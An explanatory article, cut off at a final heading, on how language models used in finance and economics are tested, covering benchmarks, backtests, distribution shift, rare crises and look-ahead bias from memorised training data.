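# Reliability of language models in finance and economics: what tests on past data can and cannot show

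## What are language models used for in finance and economics, and how are they tested?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models for general use, and banks, fund managers, economists and private investors now apply them to financial work, from finding a number in an annual report to buying and selling shares with a customer's money. Whether people should rely on a model for this work depends largely on tests, and the common tests differ considerably in what they can show.

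### The main uses

In everyday use, language models often answer questions about filings, the financial reports that listed companies must publish. An analyst might ask how many people US Steel employs, or what earnings per share Delta forecast on its latest call with investors. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, list both among their easy test questions and judge that recent models have largely mastered extracting figures from documents.

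Longer research tasks go to agents, which are language models running in software that lets them search the web, open documents and do calculations. They choose each step based on the result of the last. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical task. Dayforce, which makes payroll software, reported an adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million for 2024, and an analyst who regards software development as a real cost wants to know whether that figure is too high. The agent has to find the right filing and year, check that the company's adjustments don't already deduct that cost, and subtract the $90.1 million Dayforce spent on software development, which leaves $320.4 million.

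Economists also use language models to forecast inflation, growth or unemployment. Statistical offices publish these figures with a delay, so in early December a forecaster still has to estimate November's inflation rate. A nowcast is an estimate like this, for a period that has just ended or is still under way.

The newest use is choosing and placing trades. On 25 August 2026 the Munich bank Scalable Capital (2026) opened its platform to outside AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A customer can tell the assistant to lower the limit on an order for Siemens shares to 5% below the current asking price. The assistant prepares the change, and the customer approves every trade and savings plan before it takes effect. The assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). Scalable's co-chief executive,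 Erik Podzuweit, thinks AI could raise customers' average returns but concedes that this has not yet been shown, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*.

The American broker Robinhood leaves more to the software. In May 2026 it let customers connect their own agents to a separate trading account. Robinhood (2026) warned that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that AI-driven strategies "may perform poorly under certain market conditions". In late September it began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026) reports that customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and choose to confirm each transaction. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under the earlier version.

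### Training and the knowledge cutoff

A developer trains a language model on an enormous collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit that text well. Ordinary use after release does not change the parameters.

A trained model's parameters retain much of what its training text contained, including past share prices and inflation rates, which the model can reproduce (memorisation), although it has no stored documents to consult. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 may well reproduce the inflation figures for 2023, but it can give the figure for June 2026 only if someone supplies it or a search tool finds it, and it does not retain the figure after the task. Developers usually state a cutoff, but the date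 that researchers measure can differ from it.

### Fixed question sets

Most published scores come from giving a model a fixed set of questions with known answers and counting the correct replies. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large American companies from 1999 to 2019. One question is how the number of shares vested at Garmin, meaning shares to which employees had gained full rights, changed from 2005 to 2006. The text of the report gives the total value of those shares as 8,249 in 2005 and 9,413 in 2006, and a table gives the value per option as $9.48 and $20.01. The intended solution is to divide each year's total by that year's value per option and subtract, which gives a fall of about 400. The best system of 2021 answered 65% of such questions correctly, compared with 91% for human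 experts.

*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) widened the range to 36 datasets and 24 tasks, including classifying the tone of news, scoring credit risks and predicting share prices. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4, and found them strong at extracting facts from text and weak at forecasting. Those models are now out of date, and test designers have turned to research by agents.

Wang and colleagues, who reported their results in June 2026, assembled 928 questions of this newer sort, including the Dayforce problem. Graders award points for each correct step as well as for the final answer. The best agent earned 58.8% of the points, and every agent got fewer than 45% of the final answers right. The questions are hard partly because Wang and colleagues included only those that their own agent and at least one other leading system had failed. They released only 50 of the questions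 because published answers can end up in the training data of later models.

Zhang and colleagues at the company Samaya AI wrote 220 research requests, some of them very demanding. In one, the system must first find large biotechnology companies with late-stage drug trials due to report results in 2025 and rank them by how much analysts disagree about their value. Samaya's own product came first, meeting 56.0% of the grading criteria, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best of the general models at 49.2%. Samaya has an interest in its own product doing well, but Zhang and colleagues have released the questions and the grading code.

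Wang and colleagues disallowed phrases such as "the latest quarter" so that the correct answer would not change months later. Zhang and colleagues attached a date to every request and excluded predictions of future events. High scores on these question sets would therefore be evidence of skill at research, but not at forecasting.

Even a question that looks ahead can have a fixed answer. One item from Wang and colleagues concerns the growth of the online-course company Udemy in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It stipulates that existing business customers will keep up 97% of their spending and that new ones will add $25 million. The starting revenue was $527.20 million a year, so the calculation runs:

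527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38, a rise of 1.74%.

That answer stays correct whatever happened to Udemy. The revenue in a 2024 filing doesn't change in a boom or a crash either, so a model that reads it correctly this year will very probably do so next year. But whether a forecast or trade succeeds depends on how investors, companies and central banks behave at the time, which can change (distribution shift).

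A single model's scores show some of this contrast. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on questions drawn from a financial platform's real users. The model got 89.2% of the financial calculations right, and it predicted a share's closing price to within 1% in 32.1% of cases. The 32.1% is hard to judge alone, since a forecast of "no change" would also succeed on every day when the share barely moved. GPT-5 got only 18.8% on a task that involved rating the mood of investors, even though its questions had fixed answers.

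### Backtests and live tests

A backtest simulates how a forecast or trading strategy would have done on past data. Robinhood offers backtests to customers. In its example, the customer backtests a mean-reversion strategy before letting an agent run it. The strategy buys shares that have fallen unusually far and sells them when they return to their usual level.

To backtest a language model, a researcher picks a past period and gives the model the prices and news available on the first day. The researcher records the model's trade, moves the simulation forward a day, and repeats the process until the period ends. The researcher then values the trades at historical market prices. Trading costs can make a strategy lose money even when its predictions are good. For example, a strategy that gains 0.10% on each trade before costs loses money if it pays 0.15% in charges.

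Published reports often omit such details. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 trading systems from the literature up to September 2026, all tested through a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. The reports on 50 of them describe a time-consistent split, in which the data for building the system come before the data for testing it. The reports on 47 include explicit trading costs. Readers cannot tell whether the other teams took the same care without reporting it.

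In a live test, researchers record predictions or trades before the outcome exists. Guo and colleagues built one in which models manage a simulated portfolio at real market prices. The models decide each hour whether to trade, and the system deducts fees and accounts for delay and slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. However, simulated orders never reach the exchange, so they cannot move the price as real orders can. Live tests are also slow because a year of evidence takes a year to collect, while a backtest can cover ten years in an afternoon.

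### From in-sample to out-of-sample

Statisticians rank tests of a forecast by how much of the answer was available to the person or model that made it. An economist in 2026 might test how well a current model forecasts inflation by using 2022, when US consumer prices rose by about 8% on average, far more than most forecasters had expected.

The weakest test is to ask the model for the 2022 figure. The training data contain that figure many times over, so this is an in-sample test, meaning a test on data used to build the forecaster. If the model answers 8%, it has recalled the figure correctly, but this doesn't show whether it can forecast.

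In a pseudo out-of-sample test, the economist tells the model that the date is 31 December 2021, supplies data only up to that day and asks for an inflation forecast for 2022. The method is sound for ordinary statistical models, because an economist can re-estimate an equation using only data up to 2021. Giving a language model a date changes its input but not its parameters. A reply of 8% might reflect good reasoning about supply shortages and government spending, or it might come from the training data. Look-ahead bias is the increase in a forecaster's score that comes from having information from after the forecast date.

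An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that the model cannot have seen in training. To test forecasts for 2022, an economist could use a model whose training data end in 2021, but that model would be far weaker than one built in 2026, so its score would be a poor guide to how well newer models forecast. The economist can instead test a current model on a later period. If the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2026, the test can use the post-cutoff window, from February to the present, as long as the model has no web access. In a live test, the model forecasts outcomes that have not happened yet, such as those in 2027.

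### Reading a trading result

To evaluate trades, researchers usually start with the return, which is the gain or loss as a percentage of the money invested. The percentage of correct answers is the wrong measure because one large loss can outweigh many small gains. Researchers compare the return with that of buy-and-hold, which means buying a set of assets at the start and keeping it unchanged. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over four invented years under each approach.

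| | Buy-and-hold | Trading strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Return in year 1 | +12% | +20% |
| Return in year 2 | +12% | +20% |
| Return in year 3 | −8% | −20% |
| Return in year 4 | +12% | +20% |
| Final value of $1,000 | $1,293 | $1,382 |
| Average yearly return | 7% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of returns | 10% | 20% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum drawdown | 8% | 20% |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary. If the risk-free rate is 2%, as a safe government bond might pay, buy-and-hold scores (7 − 2) / 10 = 0.5 and the trading strategy scores (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.4. The strategy earned more in total but less for each unit of risk. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. The strategy's portfolio dropped from $1,440 to $1,152, or 20%, though daily prices might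 have shown a deeper fall within the year.

The choice of test period matters as much as the choice of measure. A test that stopped after the second year would have shown the strategy ahead by 44% to 25%, with no drawdown.

### What reliability means here

A system is reliable only if its test scores carry over to real use. Wang and colleagues caution against treating their scores as validation for financial decisions. A model's score can also change with the tools it is given. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Robinhood's customers can choose, met 45.0% of Zhang and colleagues' criteria with six specialised tools, including a database of company filings, and 33.0% with web search alone.

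For trading, reliability also requires that losses stay bounded in bad periods. Hong describes a June 2026 experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth tested this. It gave four AI models historical front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, withheld what the markets did next and let the models trade. Over roughly 200 sessions, Claude beat human players 76% of the time and ChatGPT did so 63% of the time. Because the days were in the past, the design is pseudo out-of-sample, and some of that success may be recall. Recall less easily explains the sizes of the bets. The models' average positions in shares were 7 to 12 times their capital, and the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. At 12 times capital, a 9% move in the wrong direction loses 108% of the money.

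Bet size depends on confidence, which in a reliable system matches accuracy. Of all the forecasts a model rates 70% likely, about 70% should come true. The Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake, shows how costly a mismatch can be. For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, with a probability *p* of winning, the formula gives a stake of 2*p* − 1 as a share of one's money. A trader with a true 55% chance of winning should stake 10%. If the trader believes the chance is 75%, the stake becomes 50%, and a single loss takes half the money. Elm's researchers found that the models understood the Kelly criterion in theory but struggled to apply it when they traded.

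## Why might the past not show what comes next?

Even an out-of-sample test, which is free of look-ahead bias, measures performance only in the period it covered. A forecaster that did well then may do badly once the economy or the markets change. This problem is much older than language models and also affects human analysts and simple equations.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A forecasting problem has inputs, *x*, and an outcome, *y*. For a lender, *x* might be an applicant's income and *y* whether the applicant repays the loan. The probability of each combination is the product of two parts:

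P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of applicant is. P(y|x), the probability of *y* given *x*, describes how likely each kind is to repay. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. The table shows both kinds of shift for an invented lender.

| | Applicants with low incomes | Default rate, low incomes | Default rate, high incomes | Overall default rate |
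|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| After covariate shift | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| After concept shift | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |

After the covariate shift, a model that predicts 10% and 2% is still right about each group. The lender can see from the application forms that more people with low incomes are applying and adjust its expected losses. After the concept shift, which a recession might cause, the forms look the same as before, so the lender learns that the model is wrong about both groups only when borrowers stop paying.

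Covariate shift can also make predictions less reliable when the inputs move outside the range of the past data. A model built while interest rates were near zero has to extrapolate to predict how borrowers behave at 5%.

Real cases often mix changes in P(x) with changes in P(y|x). *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a credit score that relies on income may slowly fail as pay goes up. But if prices also rise, a $50,000 salary buys less and no longer implies the same ability to repay, so P(y|x) changes too. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the term "pure covariate drift" for cases in which only P(x) changes.

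Concept shift is the harder problem for forecasters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, found little research that addresses it in time series. Concept shift has several sources in finance.

### Policy changes behaviour

In the early 1970s, economists compared government policies by running them through equations estimated from past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this method could not work, even if the equations forecast well. The numbers in such equations summarise how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect, including what the government will do. A new policy changes these expectations, which changes the decisions and therefore the numbers. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

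One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had treated each credit as permanent, but governments often use such credits temporarily, to lift investment in a slump. In Lucas's model, the extra investment when a credit begins is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital, *d* is the share of its value that equipment loses each year, *p* is the chance that a credit now in force will last another year, and *q* is the chance that a missing credit will appear next year. Lucas used 0.14 for *r* and 0.15 for *d*. If companies believe that the credit is permanent and had not expected it, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and the expression equals 0.29. If they know that credits last one year and come after gaps of about five years, *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.2, and it equals 1.31. The same credit has about 4.5 times the effect,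 because companies hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays in investment.

Another example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. Suppose that output rises above normal by half the difference between actual and expected inflation. While people expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above normal. An economist with data from that period sees a stable trade-off and might advise the government to accept 4% inflation permanently. If it does, people come to expect 4%, the difference falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. The economist could not have learned this from the earlier data, because expected inflation had never changed.

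Lucas wrote that his critique was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, since expectations usually adjust slowly and forecasters can keep correcting their equations. A language model that has forecast next month's inflation well may therefore keep forecasting it well for some time. But that record is not evidence that the model can predict what would happen if a central bank adopted a new rule.

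*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) applies the critique to financial authorities, whose actions in one crisis change how banks and investors respond to the next. For example, a bank that has seen governments save its rivals may take more risk. This is part of why the record of one crisis is a poor guide to the next.

### Traders remove the patterns they exploit

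A market pattern can fade because people have discovered it. If shares with some feature reliably did well the following month, traders who knew this would buy them early. Their buying would raise the price at once and leave less to gain later.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff measured how returns changed after the original studies for portfolios based on 97 variables that 80 academic studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst, meaning that it borrowed and sold those shares to profit if they fell. The portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month during the years that the original study covered, 0.402% between the end of those data and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

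McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio's returns with its returns in the original study's data. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. These figures help separate the effect of luck from the effect of traders learning about a pattern. Researchers who try many variables will find some that fit past prices by luck, and returns based on those should fall as soon as the original data end. Luck can therefore explain at most the 26% drop. The further 32 points came after publication, when more traders could learn of the pattern.

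Other findings also point to trading as the cause. Trading volume in the shares rose after publication, and so did short selling of the shares predicted to do badly. Returns after publication were lower for patterns in shares that are cheap and easy to trade, where competitors can act most freely. The patterns did not vanish altogether, and returns from a few increased. McLean and Pontiff note that this happened with buying recent winners after a well-known 1993 paper on the subject. Their data end in 2013, so they cannot show how quickly patterns fade when traders can use language models to read new papers.

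A language model has probably read about the famous market patterns, and so have many of its users' competitors. If the model proposes one, a backtest that starts decades ago will include the years before the pattern was published, so the average return will overstate what a trader can earn now.

### Structural breaks

In *Forecasting with Breaks* (2006), Clements and Hendry define a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters and show that the damage to forecasts depends on which parameters change.

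Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and after an unusual year it tends to return halfway to that average. The forecast for next year is then 2 plus half the difference between this year's inflation and 2. If the average rises permanently to 6% and inflation stays at that level, the equation forecasts 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4%. The forecast will be two points too low every year, because the equation still uses the old average of 2%.

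Now suppose the average stays at 2% but the effects of unusual years fade more slowly, so the forecasts should use 0.8 instead of 0.5. The forecasts get worse, but they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors cancel over time. A change in the average, by contrast, produces the long runs of errors in one direction that people remember as forecasting failures.

A cruder rule, which predicts that next year will be like this year, would miss the jump from 2% to 6% by four points and then recover at once. In calm times it is less accurate than the equation, because it carries every unusual year forward into the next. A test on calm data would therefore favour the equation, even though it handles the break worse.

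It also matters when the break occurs. A forecaster may be able to adjust for a break that comes before the forecast, because recent data contain some trace of it, but the data contain no trace of a break that comes afterwards.

### Crises are few and unlike one another

The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, according to figures that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. A ten-year backtest in one such country will usually include no crisis.

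Researchers can look for more cases in other countries. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Its definition requires both serious distress, such as bank runs or heavy losses, and large-scale intervention by the authorities. Only five countries had more than two: Argentina had four, and Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nicaragua and Ukraine had three each.

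The 164 cases come in waves, so they are not independent evidence. Laeven and Valencia identify waves in Latin America in the early 1980s, after the breakup of the Soviet Union, around Mexico's crisis in the mid-1990s, in Asia later that decade and worldwide in 2008. Countries in the same wave share a cause or spread the crisis to one another, so a forecaster that predicted one country's crisis correctly would probably have predicted many of the others.

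The causes of crises also differ. The 2008 crisis began inside the financial system. Most of the 13 cases that Laeven and Valencia have added since their last update began outside it. Several followed the fall in oil prices that started in late 2014 and hit producers such as Angola and Azerbaijan. Many feared that the 2020 pandemic would set off a wave of bank failures, but it did not. Laeven and Valencia credit government support and the stronger bank rules introduced after 2008, which changed how a recession affects banks. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Laeven and Valencia call the speed unprecedented and attribute it partly to online banking. A model of bank runs based on data from earlier decades would have overestimated how much time the authorities had to respond.

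Danielsson and Uthemann find the same three weaknesses behind every crisis. Financial firms borrow heavily, everyone rushes for the safest assets under stress, and nobody can see clearly who will bear the losses. But the details are always new, and they determine which data matter. In 2008 the crucial data concerned risky American mortgages packed into complex securities, though this became obvious only afterwards. Danielsson and Uthemann add that this is almost inevitable, because the authorities would have prevented any crisis they saw coming. That goes a little too far, since officials can see a danger and lack the power or will to act, but prevention does remove some predictable crises from the record.

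Test datasets can contain even fewer failures than the historical record. Many leave out companies that went bankrupt or left the stock exchange, so they lack the data that would show what a collapse looks like. This omission inflates scores through survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 research papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 1.2% mentioned this bias.

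### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a trading strategy gains 1% in an ordinary month. Each month there is also a 2% chance of a crash, in which it loses 60%. Its average monthly return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%

so it is a bad strategy. The chance that 24 months pass without a crash is 0.98 multiplied by itself 24 times, or about 62%. Most two-year backtests therefore show 24 gains in a row, a total return of 27% and a maximum drawdown of zero. The remaining 38% show a loss of about half the money or worse. No two-year backtest shows anything close to the true average.

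Keeping only the strategies with the best results makes this worse. If a researcher tests 100 strategies of this kind, about 62 will have a perfect record, and the researcher will choose among those. Longer tests help slowly, and about 9% of ten-year backtests would still contain no crash. The most likely number of crashes in ten years is two, which would turn $1,000 into about $518.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) built a similar case from real prices. Its invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below a set level. The fund collected the price of the options every month and paid out only if the index fell by more than about 7%. From January 1992 to December 1999, it lost money in 6 of 96 months, compared with 36 for the index, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.94,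 against 0.98. It lost 18.3% in its worst month, August 1998, but still ended that year up 87.3%. The test period starts after October 1987, when the index lost about a fifth of its value in one day.

Lo also calculated how much data an investor would need to measure such a risk directly. If an event has a true probability *p* each year, an estimate from *T* years of data has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). For an event with a 5% yearly probability, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data.

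The same kind of arithmetic applies to a model that has come through several crises. Suppose that it has passed *k* independent crises without failing, and that its true failure rate per crisis is *f*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − f) multiplied by itself *k* times. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *f*:

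f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Crises passed without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that fails in 53% of crises would still pass four out of four about one time in twenty. The true failure rate may be much lower, but four passes are too few to rule out one that high.

The formula assumes independent crises. If all 164 crises in Laeven and Valencia's database were independent, a perfect record would limit the failure rate to 1.8%. Treating the five waves as five crises raises that limit to 45%, and the right figure lies between the two. The record would also have to come from forecasting, not memorisation, so for a model released this year, only crises since its knowledge cutoff count. If there have been none, *k* is zero and the record sets no limit on the failure rate.

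### Why more ordinary data do not help

Collecting more data may not fill the gaps in a forecaster's evidence. The financial system produces terabytes of data a day, as Danielsson (2025) observes in *AI and financial stability*, but little of it concerns the events that matter most. For the invented strategy above, a researcher could replace 24 monthly returns with about 500 daily ones. This would make the estimate of the gain in ordinary months very precise, but the data would still contain no crashes, and so no information about how often they occur or how much they cost.

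Adding data from calm periods can make an estimate worse. For example, if inflation is 8% for 8 years and 2% for 40 years, the average is 3%. Ten more years at 2% lower the average to 2.8% and make it look more certain, although neither figure describes a high-inflation year. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) argues that this effect is why most forecasters failed to predict the inflation of 2021, as decades of stable prices dominated the data behind their models.

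Correlations between assets have the same problem. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated in normal times but share a common shock in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each period, and the variance of the shock is ten times that of the funds' ordinary returns, the correlation over all periods is about 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the funds move in step. During a catastrophe it is 0.91, so an investor who holds both funds to reduce risk loses most of that protection. Something like this happened in the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and many investments that had seemed unrelated fell together.

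### Can text about earlier crises fill the gap?

A language model has one advantage over an equation fitted to prices, which is that its training text includes histories of the crash of 1929, the inflation of the 1970s and many bank runs, along with explanations of how they spread. If every crisis involves heavy borrowing, a rush for safety and hidden losses, a model might recognise these features in a new form, as an experienced banker might.

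Some evidence suggests that old episodes can help forecast new ones if the forecaster picks the right episode. Stevanović re-estimated a simple inflation equation on data from 1973 to 1980 alone, and it came much closer to the 2021 figures than the same equation fitted to the full record. Stevanović argues that rising commodity prices and supply problems pointed to the 1970s by December 2020, but chose that period in hindsight. The paper also reports that Claude and ChatGPT forecast higher inflation when told to answer as an economist with long experience than as a young one. The role changed the forecasts, but the models had been trained on text from after 2021, so the experiment cannot show that reading about the 1970s made them better forecasters.

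Most accounts of a crisis are written afterward, by people who already know which of thousands of signals mattered. A language model that explains the 2008 crisis well may only be repeating those accounts. Kong and colleagues argue that language models tend to turn conflicting evidence into smooth stories, and that stories fitted to past markets apply less well when the regime changes. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens in a crisis.

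A direct test would compare two point-in-time models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. A developer could train both on text up to 2006 but remove accounts of earlier financial crises from one model's training data. Researchers would then give both models the news and data of 2007 and ask which banks and countries were in danger. If the model trained with the accounts did better, and the result held for pairs of models with cutoffs before the Asian crisis and other waves of crises, the accounts would probably be the reason. Point-in-time models have much less training text than current models, so a poor result would not show what a current model could do. To test that, researchers would need forecasts recorded before the next crisis, or invented scenarios in which the writers decide what happens.

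Any such test would have to count false alarms, since a model that always warns of a crisis will never miss one. Suppose a model warns in 80% of crisis years and 10% of calm ones. With one crisis year in 43, 430 years of data from different countries would contain 10 crisis years and 420 calm ones. The model would give 8 correct warnings and 42 false ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be right. Researchers should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as a warning whenever lending grows unusually fast, to see whether the text it has processed makes its warnings any better than the rule's.

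## Is the model forecasting or remembering?

A language model's success at forecasting past months or crises is evidence of skill only if the model did not use information about what happened afterwards. A pseudo out-of-sample test cannot ensure this, because the model's parameters retain many later outcomes.

In an early demonstration, Sarkar and Vafa (2024, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*) gave Meta's Llama 2 transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors, and asked it to list the risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19" did not exist at the time of the calls, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers, including one about the video-call company Zoom. Instructing the model not to use future information did not eliminate the leak.

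They also asked the model to name the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives, based on the candidates' biographies. Where the margin of victory was between 0.5% and 2%, the model was right 70–80% of the time. Nobody can forecast such close elections that well from biographies, so the model must have drawn on its knowledge of the results. But this test works only for events that nobody could have foreseen, and most economic outcomes are partly predictable.

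### Every answer has two explanations

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, set out the difficulty formally. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model would have forecast at some past date *t*. That is the answer the model would give if its developer had trained it in the same way, but only on text up to date *t*. Call the parameters of that imaginary model θₜ and those of the real model, trained on everything, θ. Then

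wanted answer = f(question, θₜ)

observed answer = f(question, θ)

The question is the same in both lines and may contain nothing from after date *t*. Only the parameters differ, and the researcher can observe only the second answer.

In the example of the economist who asks for 2022's inflation as if it were the end of 2021, each possible reply has two explanations:

| Reply | If the model used only knowledge up to 2021 | If the model used later knowledge |
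|---|---|---|
| 8% | It forecast well | It recalled the published figure |
| 3% | It forecast badly | It reproduced what forecasters expected in 2021 |

A bad forecast is therefore as ambiguous as a good one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of instructions resolves the ambiguity. Whatever the model replies, the forecast it would have made without knowledge of later events could still be any of the possible answers, so economists call that forecast non-identified. The ambiguity remains if a developer retrains the model to forget later events, because its answers alone cannot show whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

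The proof concerns what a model's answers can establish without further assumptions. Other evidence, such as a direct test of what the model can recall, may make one explanation much more likely. Passing a recall test proves memorisation, but a model that fails may still have memorised the data if the wording of the prompt did not trigger recall. For example, when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked for Apple's month-end share price by date alone, its average error was 36%. When the prompt included the two previous months' prices, the error fell to 6%. Some of that improvement needs no memory, because last month's price is a good guess for this month's. But the model also got the direction of the change right in 84% of months, compared with 56% in the few months it answered after its knowledge cutoff.

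Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a short test on data from after a model's training cutoff cannot rule out memory. Many researchers report a long backtest as their main result and conclude that memory played no part if the model scores similarly in such a test. Suppose memory raises a model's accuracy on past months from 50% to 60%. With 17 post-cutoff months, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 17), or about 12 percentage points, so the test would usually miss the 10-point gap. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 100 months. If there are enough post-cutoff data for an informative test, that test should supply the main result.

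### Hindsight in tasks that are not forecasts

Knowledge of later events can also affect tasks that do not look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of classifying the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, but the same model trained on text that also covers the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. The difference would come from the model's parameters, since the article is the same in both cases.

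They call a task future-variant if θ and θₜ give different answers, and future-invariant if the answers are the same. Since nobody can observe θₜ, they suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It usually wouldn't if the task is to find a reported number, a date or a company name in a document, but it usually would if the task is to judge tone, importance or risk. Even a task that resembles copying, such as extracting every risk mentioned in a 2007 earnings call, requires the model to decide what counts as a risk, and its training text describes which risks led to disaster.

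A model's memory of past events can mislead even a researcher who never asks it for a forecast. If the researcher uses a current model to rate thousands of articles from 2007 and finds that negative ratings predicted falling house prices, the ratings may already reflect the model's knowledge of the fall.

Among the common tests, the Dayforce calculation is future-invariant, although a model could still recall the reported profit instead of finding it in the filing. Rating investors' mood and predicting a closing price are future-variant, so a high score on past data could come from memory.

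### What GPT-4o could reproduce

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then measured how much one model had memorised. They asked a version of GPT-4o whose training data end in October 2023 for economic and financial figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. The table compares the model's answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for October 2023 to February 2025.

| Question to GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
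|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of a set of *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |

The average error in recalled month-end share prices since 2014 was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. GPT-4o also gave the exact date of a newspaper's headlines 47% of the time. This matters for Elm Wealth's experiment, in which models traded on past front pages of the same newspaper, because a model that can date a page may also be able to recall what the market did next.

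The usual precaution is to tell the model not to use information from after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure. The model was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to the end of 2010 and 98.0% of those after. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen sharply after 2010. In a separate test on six quarters after the model's real cutoff, accuracy was 40%. Because that sample is so small, the daily share-index results are better evidence that recall ends at the cutoff.

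The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The 97.6% and 98.0% come from a version that stated the limit only in the system prompt, the general instructions that a developer sets before the user's question. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the limit in the question itself, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13. The model appears to have followed the instruction more closely in this version, but its parameters may still have contained the figures it did not give. A similar instruction had little effect for the S&P 500. When they told the model to use nothing from after the previous day, its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction.

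Removing names and dates, another common precaution, did not reliably hide which company a text was about in one test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of earnings calls, replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company and the quarter. The model named the company correctly in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in at least 85% of those by Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla. It also identified a 2018 call by Ethan Allen, a much smaller company that makes furniture, from remarks about production delays, shipments and design centres.

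The model identified large companies 66% of the time and small ones 31% of the time. Dates were harder to identify, with the model giving the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 1% of Microsoft's. Identifying the company without the date is less useful for recalling a particular outcome, though it may be enough to recall that the company did well over the following decade.

### What models claim to know

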